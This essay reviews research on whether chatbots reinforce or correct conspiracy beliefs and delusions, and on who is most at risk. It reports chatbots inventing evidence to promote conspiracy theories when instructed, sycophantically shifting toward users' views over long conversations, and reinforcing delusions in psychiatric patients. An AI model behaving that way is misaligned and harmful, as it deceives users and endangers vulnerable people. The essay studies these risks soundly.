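| Unrelated chat | The conversation was about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 points |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a large difference. In the first experiment, the standardised fall in belief was 0.54 with the standard dialogue and 0.22 without facts. The results hardly changed when the researchers measured belief in two other ways. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the standard dialogue, compared with 17% after a single message and 1.5% after an unrelated chat.

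The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, even though it left no room for a relationship to develop. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to about 100%. A well-researched letter might therefore have much of the same effect, if someone could write one for each believer.

The experiments could have missed smaller effects. In the first, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the effect of the standard dialogue, so a friendly manner might still add a point or two. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, so they may not include the most committed believers. However, belief fell by about 8 points even among those who called the theory very important to their view of the world.

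### When friends and family believe it too

In the second experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants what share of their friends and family had ever told them they agreed with the theory. Answers ran from 0, for none, to 100, for all. This is relevant to Osler because participants who answered above 0 already had social validation from real people.

Among participants who answered 80 or more, about a quarter of the sample, the standard dialogue still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. Across all participants, the difference was about 13 points. The smaller effect might mean that friends' agreement partly protects a belief, but the overall trend was small enough to be due to chance.

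This is a problem for any version of Osler's argument in which social validation makes a belief impossible to correct. She doesn't need to claim that much, since agreement could make a belief feel real and still leave it open to a good counterargument. The experiment also isolated participants from their friends during the conversation, and they gave their second rating straight afterwards, before anyone at home could argue that the chatbot was part of the cover-up.

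### Facts or company?

*Just the Facts* comes close to testing the two halves of Osler's dual function separately. When the researchers told the chatbot only to inform, it became much less friendly (its score for building rapport and finding common ground fell by 1.4 standard deviations) but persuaded people just as well. Without facts, the chatbot was as friendly as in the standard dialogue but much less persuasive. It acknowledged people's feelings, told stories and asked them to think of the victims of events such as 9/11.

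Costello, Pennycook and Rand also compared individual conversations. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's opening message on 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers grouped into five. Scoring one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief. The difference was 3.2 points for citing sources and experts, and practically zero for rapport. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and it shows only a correlation, but it agrees with the randomised comparisons.

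When the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, they mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness. In an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which the paper cites, belief fell about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

So when a chatbot corrects a conspiracy theory, it seems to work mainly as a source of information. Company may matter more when a chatbot reinforces one. Changing a believer's mind requires giving them a reason, but a believer who already has reasons may only want to hear that they aren't alone. *Just the Facts* didn't test a chatbot that agreed with people in this way. Even the version that offered sympathy and no facts told them they were wrong.

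Participants in these experiments were also responding to a chatbot that had been instructed to challenge them. In the stolen-election example, by contrast, the believer decides what to ask and which suggestions to pursue, and nobody has told the chatbot to correct anything.

Some evidence about the effects of content and flattery when a chatbot takes the user's side comes from studies of ordinary political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people's views hardened because of one-sided facts. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied content and flattery separately in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters rank candidates by preference. Participants got information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a very flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a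 smaller effect of its own.

Content therefore seems to matter most, whether a chatbot strengthens a belief or weakens it, but flattery also has some effect when the aim is to win someone over. Few people have strong views on ranked-choice voting, however, and the balance between content and flattery could be different for someone who has lost friends over a theory and can now discuss it only with a chatbot.

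### Chatbots with instructions to mislead

If facts persuade people, false or selective facts might persuade them too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

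| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
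| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

The researchers allowed every chatbot to lie except the version limited to accurate arguments. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where they asked it to, as often as the version without safeguards. One participant was at first 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, supposed chemicals in the white trails behind aircraft. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

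GPT-5.2 was the exception, following the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory in only about a fifth of conversations and arguing against the theory in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was told to persuade. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude and 89% for Gemini. Companies can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though most hadn't done so by early 2026.

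Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by about two-thirds but didn't remove it. The model could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, which fact-checking each sentence wouldn't catch. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, and let the user infer that the government is running one now.

The truth did have some advantages. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misled participants also had a second conversation that corrected the false claims, and afterwards they believed the theory less than they had at the start. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended at 10%. But the researchers arranged for the correction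 to come immediately, and an ordinary user may never get one.

In the last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, which raised belief by more than 20 points, the share rose by only about 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

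This result bears on Osler's suggestion that a chatbot's agreement can move a belief from a private world into the shared one. The participants became more certain of their beliefs but not much more willing to express them publicly. Perhaps they still expected other people to disagree, or worried about looking foolish. A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may be too little to change that, and a hypothetical post is a poor guide to how someone like Chail would act. But the result suggests that people can come to believe something more strongly without treating it as common knowledge.

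### What chatbots say by default

The persuasion experiments show that a chatbot can mislead people when asked to, but not how often this happens, because few users ask for it. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed that a chatbot can also mislead people without being asked.

Audits test what real chatbots say without special instructions. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as a "casually curious" user in November 2024 and asked seven chat systems about nine conspiracy theories. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, such as one asking why Donald Trump and Elon Musk got away with rigging the 2024 election.

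Most systems described the theory and then contradicted it, in 78% of replies to the leading questions and 73% of replies to the neutral ones, so building the theory into the question didn't make them more likely to accept it. But Claude went along with the story of the Swiss inheritance, which no public record contradicts.

Nearly all the systems, however, were noncommittal about who killed President Kennedy. Google's Gemini declined to answer 36 questions, mostly political ones, and recommended a Google search instead. Grok had a joking "Fun Mode", since removed from its menu, which treated the question of whether Trump had rigged the election as a mystery and said there was "evidence of smoke". It also pointed people who asked about 9/11 to websites that promote the inside-job theory.

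These models are now old. A more important limit of the audit is that FitzGerald and colleagues asked only one question per conversation, while the believer Osler describes would keep going after an unwelcome answer.

Chatbots look worse in longer conversations. Five of the fourteen opening messages that Kirgis and colleagues used were about conspiracies, including secret weather control and the staged release of UFO evidence. Research assistants scored every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. With GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website, the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones in all five conspiracy conversations. When the simulated user showed signs of mania or psychosis, the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones in three conversations out of five. GPT-4o apparently responded better to possible illness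 than to an odd theory from someone who seemed well.

GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, scoring 1.1 per reply against 3.6 across all fourteen conversations. Its score for pushing back was only slightly higher, at 0.4 against 0.3, and it still flattered the user more than it disagreed. GPT-5 would therefore suit a believer who wants to keep talking, though it might add less to the theory than GPT-4o did. Kirgis and colleagues ran few conversations, the two assistants who scored the replies agreed only moderately, and the simulated user had instructions to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking if it led there.

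In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users who push their views. They had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a populist on the right to an anti-establishment activist on the left, and discuss immigration, vaccines and elections with ChatGPT and Grok. The right-wing populist believed that the electoral system was open to manipulation. Each character tried to convert the chatbot and stopped when it succeeded or gave up.

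According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources, depending on the politics they inferred. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest with the most extreme characters. Sometimes the chatbots then encouraged users to act on their views in the real world. Osler describes a similar case, in which a believer wants to know what to do about the supposedly stolen election.

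A chatbot can move towards the populist character's views without endorsing a conspiracy theory. The character also thought that people have a right to question elections, and a chatbot could reasonably agree with that. No person's beliefs changed in this audit, because both sides of the conversation were programs. Still, compared with the single-question audit, this one suggests that a chatbot that rejects a theory in its first reply may move towards it by its tenth.

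### Public theories and private grievances

The results are easier to reconcile if we consider who sets the chatbot's task. The debunking experiments apply when a person states a theory and the chatbot tests it because a researcher told it to or its makers trained it to. Someone who asks a recent ChatGPT model whether an election was stolen may well get an answer that tests the claim. The experiments on promotion apply when a company, a political group or the user has told the chatbot to promote a theory. For example, the maker of a companion app could give its character strong political opinions.

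Osler's stolen-election example falls between these cases, because the chatbot has no task except to help. The long audits are the best evidence on it, and they suggest that a persistent believer can get a lot of agreement from a chatbot, but they can't show how much surer the believer would become. To find out, researchers would have to let people who already hold a theory discuss it freely with an ordinary chatbot for several weeks, and compare them with people who didn't use chatbots.

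The evidence applies less directly to the grievance example, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied theories about secret plots by powerful people and excluded participants who described anything else. A man who resents women may hold some general beliefs, for instance about whom women want to date or how courts treat fathers, and a chatbot could answer those with research. But it has no research on whether his former girlfriend set out to humiliate him. If his other beliefs depend on that one, a chatbot might correct them all without changing the one he cares about.

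A conspiracy theory can also become more personal as it grows. A believer might start by asking about the number of votes in a county, which a chatbot can look up. Weeks later, they may be asking why a neighbour who volunteered at the polling station has avoided them ever since, and the official results can't explain that.

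## Who is most at risk, and what part does isolation play?

Someone who suspects a neighbour of helping to steal an election may stop speaking to the neighbour, and then to friends who find the idea absurd. As their circle shrinks, more of their conversations can be with a chatbot. Osler thinks companion chatbots appeal most to people who already feel cut off from others, but people can feel cut off in different ways.

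### Losing the shared world, or feeling shut out of it

People with psychosis often feel that they no longer live in the same world as everyone else. Even among affectionate relatives, a patient can feel that none of them sees what is going on. Osler takes this point from phenomenological psychopathology, the study of what mental illness is like for the person who has it, where writers describe the feeling as powerful and distressing. A chatbot that accepts the patient's account and develops it can make them feel that they share a world with someone again.

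Lonely people still know the shared world but feel that they have no place in it. Shame can do something similar to a person with plenty of friends. A man with gambling debts might tell ChatGPT about them months before he tells his wife, because the chatbot won't treat him differently afterward.

Osler says a companion offers all these people a listener who will engage with their perspective without rejecting or misunderstanding them. A lonely person may mainly want company, which a chatbot can provide even if it questions their side of a quarrel. But someone with a delusion may find a doubting chatbot no better than the doctors and relatives who already doubt them. If so, making companions less agreeable would do lonely users little harm, but users with delusions might stop using them.

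### What hospital records show

The most widely reported clinical figure is that 61% of patients with "AI psychosis" at one American medical centre were having their first psychotic episode. It comes from the Vanderbilt study by Bergson and colleagues, who searched the notes of 215,712 people receiving mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, which left 73 people in three groups.

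| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use had made the psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 |
| Delusions involving AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 |

Nobody knows what share of first-episode patients chatbots harm, but it must be far smaller than 61%. The comparison with ordinary users is more useful. Those patients also had psychosis, used chatbots and were about the same age, but few were in a first episode, so youth and access to ChatGPT don't seem to explain the difference. Perhaps record-keeping does, since doctors usually take their fullest history from a new patient and may be more likely to write down what a chatbot told the patient. The groups are also so small that the percentages would have changed a lot if the researchers had judged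 a few cases differently.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers a psychological explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). She says that psychosis is confusing when it begins, and that people in its early stages are "hungry for answers". Someone who has been ill for ten years has usually heard a psychiatric explanation, even if they reject it, but someone who started noticing hidden messages last week has no explanation yet, and a chatbot will supply one at any hour. This is close to Osler's description of a person whose world has become strange and who is looking for somebody to share it.

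Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had got worse, 17 were in a first episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. So at least 14 of the 17 had received mental health care before that episode, unless the records include drugs that doctors prescribed for the episode itself. Bergson and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in past hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. They didn't compare how lonely or isolated the patients were, so the study can't test Osler's argument about isolation.

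A Danish team found a wider range of problems. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The search found 126 patients, and the notes on 38 of them suggested that a chatbot might have done harm.

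Delusions got worse in 11 of the 38 cases. In six cases the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories. A calorie-counting app or a notebook could feed the same fixation, so some people are at risk from a chatbot mainly because it is a convenient tool, rather than because it is a quasi-Other.

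The Danish notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or finding company when they felt lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Comparing the 38 with the 32 doesn't show whether harm is more common than benefit, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and a patient whose chatbot helped with a shopping list has little reason to mention it to a psychiatrist.

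In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Harmful cases appeared more often in the notes over time, though he attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He advises caution for anyone with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

### How common are these conversations?

According to Psychiatric News, the Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. But John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news and says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came.

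The two impressions can be reconciled. The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013% of those receiving mental health care, or about one in 7,700. At that rate, a psychiatrist who saw 1,000 patients over the period would probably meet none. A specialist in psychosis like Torous should see more, but perhaps not enough to notice a wave.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues say their own figure "converges" with this, but OpenAI's percentage is about five times as high, even though it covers a single week instead of more than three years and ordinary users instead of psychiatric patients. Either hospital notes miss most cases, or OpenAI's signs pick up many people who aren't psychotic, or both. ChatGPT had 700 million users in July 2025, so 0.07% would be 490,000 people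 a week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure is better evidence of how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT than of how many it harms.

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Participants completed a standard questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they were. People with high scores were no more likely than the rest to have used generative AI, but those who had used it did so differently from other users.

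| Answer | Low risk (605 users) | Elevated risk (241 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Sees AI as a companion | 33.4% | 46.9% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Sees AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| AI gives them facts about how others are trying to harm them | 3.1% | 17.0% |

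Psychosis risk correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it to learn and explore (0.14). People at elevated risk seem to differ from others more in wanting someone to talk to than in wanting information, which supports Osler's emphasis on companionship.

The last two rows need more careful interpretation. Someone who has suspicious thoughts about people in general will probably have some about AI too, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. A few of the survey statements also aren't especially odd. One is that AI systems use their users' data to influence world events, which a reasonable critic of technology companies might believe. "Elevated risk" here means only that a clinician should look more closely. More than a quarter of the sample met that standard, and most of them will never develop psychosis.

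### Is anyone safe?

The survey by Buck and Maheux offers some support for Osler's view that a chatbot can confirm anyone's flattering self-image, not just that of a small vulnerable group. Of the 121 people who agreed that AI could reveal how special, unique or powerful they were, 53 (44%) were in the low-risk group. Low-risk users were much less likely to agree, but there were many more of them. A company that protected only users with signs of psychosis would miss nearly half of the people who agreed.

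Osler also told Nautilus that she often comes away from a conversation thinking that her chatbot is cleverer than she is and that she can't trust her own judgment, although she has every reason to think otherwise. A user with such doubts may defer to a chatbot even when it doesn't praise them. Self-doubt, as well as vanity, could therefore make people vulnerable, and a less flattering chatbot wouldn't necessarily help.

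People with no obvious vulnerability have also become severely ill. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, reports on a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development, and later for deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market. He thought this would protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025, and he wrote to several politicians about it. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs.

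After a stay on a psychiatric ward, the man gradually recovered, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard takes the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But mania often begins in early adulthood and can begin in someone with no psychiatric history, so the man might have become manic without a chatbot. The case does show that a psychiatrist couldn't have identified him as at risk by asking about his past.

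He also wasn't looking for a companion when he started. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 reported cases and likewise noticed that practical use often turned into fixation. That makes it hard to define a risk group by the kind of app people download. Torous suggests watching how people use a chatbot instead. In the Harvard Gazette interview, he says public reports of harm often involve conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice, but he adds that these features don't mean harm will follow.

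Everyone may be at some risk, but the risks are very unequal. Someone who comes to think slightly too well of their own kindness may become harder to live with, while someone with bipolar disorder who stays up for a week discussing their mission with a chatbot may lose their job, savings or life. Osler is right that the same sort of conversation can lead to both, but a doctor or regulator with limited time should worry more about the second person.

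### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

The largest experiment on this question was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. One personal prompt asked ChatGPT to help the user reflect on what they were most grateful for.

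People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This result attracted the most attention, but it is a correlation, because Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. A bad month might have made someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

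On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the beginning, and also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who typed. People assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who could talk about anything, perhaps because thinking about their lives reminded them of what was missing. The engaging voice was associated with less emotional dependence than text, though a reader of Osler might expect more because it was the most humanlike version. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked, and voice users talked for longer. Adjusting for something that the voice itself changed makes the comparison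 less reliable than a simple one between randomised groups. Some of the advantages of voice also faded or reversed among heavier users.

These results are weak evidence about the people Osler worries about. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. About seven in ten participants had never used a companion app, and the group was only moderately lonely at the start. Initial loneliness was by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end, and a short daily chat apparently did little to raise or lower it.

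Shorter studies give more favourable results. Fang and colleagues cite several that found reduced loneliness, and De Freitas and colleagues found the same in their study of AI companions. People who see humanlike qualities in a chatbot, such as consciousness, also often report less loneliness. These findings are awkward for Osler's argument but don't contradict it, because the experience that comforts a user could also make a chatbot's agreement persuasive.

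A conversation with a companion chatbot can bring relief without making someone less lonely months later. A person who feels better afterwards may have less reason to ring a friend, and the friend may eventually stop ringing too. Folk and Dunn reported in 2025 that turning to AI for companionship predicts increased loneliness four months later. Because the companionship came before the increase, this is better evidence of cause than a single survey, but it isn't proof. People may turn to a chatbot when they can already see their social life getting worse.

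### Which comes first?

Isolation could lead people to chatbots, chatbots could isolate people, or an illness could cause both the isolation and the chatbot use. All three could happen to the same person in turn, so it may be a mistake to look for a single explanation.

An illness can produce a strong link between isolation and chatbot use even if neither affects the other. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are becoming unwell, and that 60% of them are isolated and 50% use chatbots heavily. Among the other 900, both figures are 10%. Within both the unwell group and the rest, heavy users are just as likely to be isolated as everyone else. There would then be 140 heavy users, of whom 39 (28%) would be isolated, compared with 111 (13%) of the remaining 860 people. In a survey of all 1,000, heavy users would therefore be more than twice as likely to be isolated.

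A case from a programme for first-episode psychosis fits this explanation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety. His doctors had referred him because he was withdrawing from people, behaving oddly and finding coded messages in online media. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He was already withdrawn before then, so the chatbot can't have started his withdrawal, though it might have made it easier for him to stay withdrawn.

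Several clinicians worry about that later stage. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that AI use might be causing patients to isolate themselves, which generally makes mental health worse. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review, summarises a 2026 commentary by Keshavan and colleagues that lists socially isolated patients among those at risk and warns of "social substitution", in which a chatbot takes the place of people. Both claims rest on expert opinion rather than measurement. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that lost sleep, withdrawal from people and a narrowing of attention to the chatbot may all come before a person becomes seriously unstable. Relatives could treat those changes as a warning, whatever their cause.

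Among young people in general, the evidence doesn't suggest that chatbot users have nobody else to turn to. On 30 November 2026, *JAMA Network Open* published a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 about using chatbots for mental health support. According to HealthDay (2026), 34% had done so at least once and 27% within the past month. Recent users were 2.2 times as likely as others to have significant symptoms of depression, and 88% more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. But they were 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have asked family. They were no more likely to have seen a professional.

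PhillyVoice (2026) reports that 3.6% used a chatbot for this purpose every day. The most common reason was that it was always available, followed by feeling "less judged" than with people. Osler would predict the second reason among people who feel ashamed. The findings about friends and family are harder to reconcile with her view of chatbots as a refuge for lonely people, although people in distress have more reason to ask everyone for help, including a chatbot. The survey also can't rule out that a few daily users have stopped talking to anyone else, because they would barely affect the average.

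Surveys of adults suggest the same. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that 35.3% of American respondents used AI to discuss or manage mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week, and 5.5% used it heavily for this. It also found that people who had seen a human counsellor were more likely to use AI than those who had not. Other estimates vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an early 2024 survey in which 5% of 428 American students had sought mental health support from chatbots, whereas 40% of its own sample of first-year psychology students had some experience of doing so. Chatbots became more popular between the two surveys, and psychology students may also be unusually curious about them.

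Researchers need dates to establish the order of events. *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a study planned by South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, a mental health service. Researchers will review anonymised records of patients with psychosis to see whether chatbot use appears linked to the start or worsening of symptoms. Clinical notes may not record when a patient stopped seeing friends, but chat logs include exact times, and psychiatrists described by UCSF hope to learn from these logs.

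On present evidence, people with psychosis most likely withdraw from others because of their illness, then turn to a chatbot to fill the time alone. The more important question is whether the chatbot then delays recovery, which is still unknown. For most other users, a few minutes of chatbot use a day seems to have little effect on loneliness.

### Asking for reassurance

Some people go to a chatbot because they can't stop doubting. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask again and again whether they left the gas on or could have hurt someone without noticing. Someone with health anxiety may ask whether a headache is a tumour. An answer brings relief, but the doubt soon returns. Each reassurance can strengthen the habit, so therapists generally try to help people resist asking.

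An anxious person fears that something is true and wants to hear that it isn't, whereas a deluded person is certain and wants agreement. A chatbot can harm an anxious person by reassuring them over and over, even if every answer is sensible and accurate. Making the chatbot less sycophantic or more accurate wouldn't solve this problem.

A friend who is repeatedly asked for the same reassurance tends to notice and get tired of it. A chatbot answers the fortieth question as readily as the first, and a user can start a new conversation to hide the earlier questions. Search engines have a milder version of this problem. People can look up symptoms all night, but the results often include something frightening, while a chatbot can offer comfort addressed to the person who asked.

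There is little direct evidence about chatbots and reassurance-seeking. According to Petrova, some patients in the Danish records used chatbots compulsively to try to relieve the intrusive thoughts that come with OCD. These patients made up only part of a handful of cases, and the notes can't show whether they would otherwise have asked their families or Google just as often.

The reassurance can also be wrong. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes tests in which chatbots suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. For most of them the danger is a missed illness, but for someone with health anxiety even a correct answer can be a problem if it leads them to seek more reassurance.

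If a user had already asked about the same headache six times that day, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could decline to assess it again unless something had changed, and suggest waiting before asking again. That would be risky if the seventh message mentioned a new and serious symptom.

### What companions can do for people

Osler suggests in a footnote that companion chatbots, besides easing loneliness and shame, may give people room to explore who they are. She told Nautilus that she doesn't want to stigmatise these relationships. The benefits deserve more than a footnote, since some of the features she considers dangerous are also useful. A chatbot that never judges is a poor check on a delusion, but it may be the first place someone can admit that they hear voices.

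What the man with gambling debts does after admitting them to ChatGPT matters a great deal. Typing the words may help him tell his wife and so bring him back towards other people, or it may relieve him enough that he keeps hiding the debts from her. Young adults in the *JAMA Network Open* survey who used chatbots were more likely to turn to friends and family, so for many people the two kinds of support go together. But Jon-Patrick Allem, the survey's senior researcher, told HealthDay that it remains uncertain whether AI helps young adults through difficult experiences or replaces chances to get support from people.

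Chatbots that specialists design for treatment are a separate case. Buck and Maheux cite early evidence that these programs work better than a waiting list. That is a fairly low standard, because a waiting list offers no treatment, and we can infer little about Replika from a treatment program's good results. In the Aarhus University announcement, Østergaard sees some potential for chatbots in therapy and in teaching patients about their illness, but says the trials so far don't impress him.

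At three in the morning, a chatbot is often all a patient has to talk to. Morrin and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be both coping aids and destabilising influences for people vulnerable to psychosis. They suggest digital safety plans, drawn up by patients and clinicians together, rather than giving up chatbots. One proposal is an advance statement, which a person writes while well to set out how the chatbot should respond if they show signs of relapse. For example, someone with bipolar disorder could ask it to stop discussing business ideas and suggest ringing their sister if they have gone two nights without sleep. The plan would have to stay in place during a relapse, when a person may feel better than they ever have and may well delete it.
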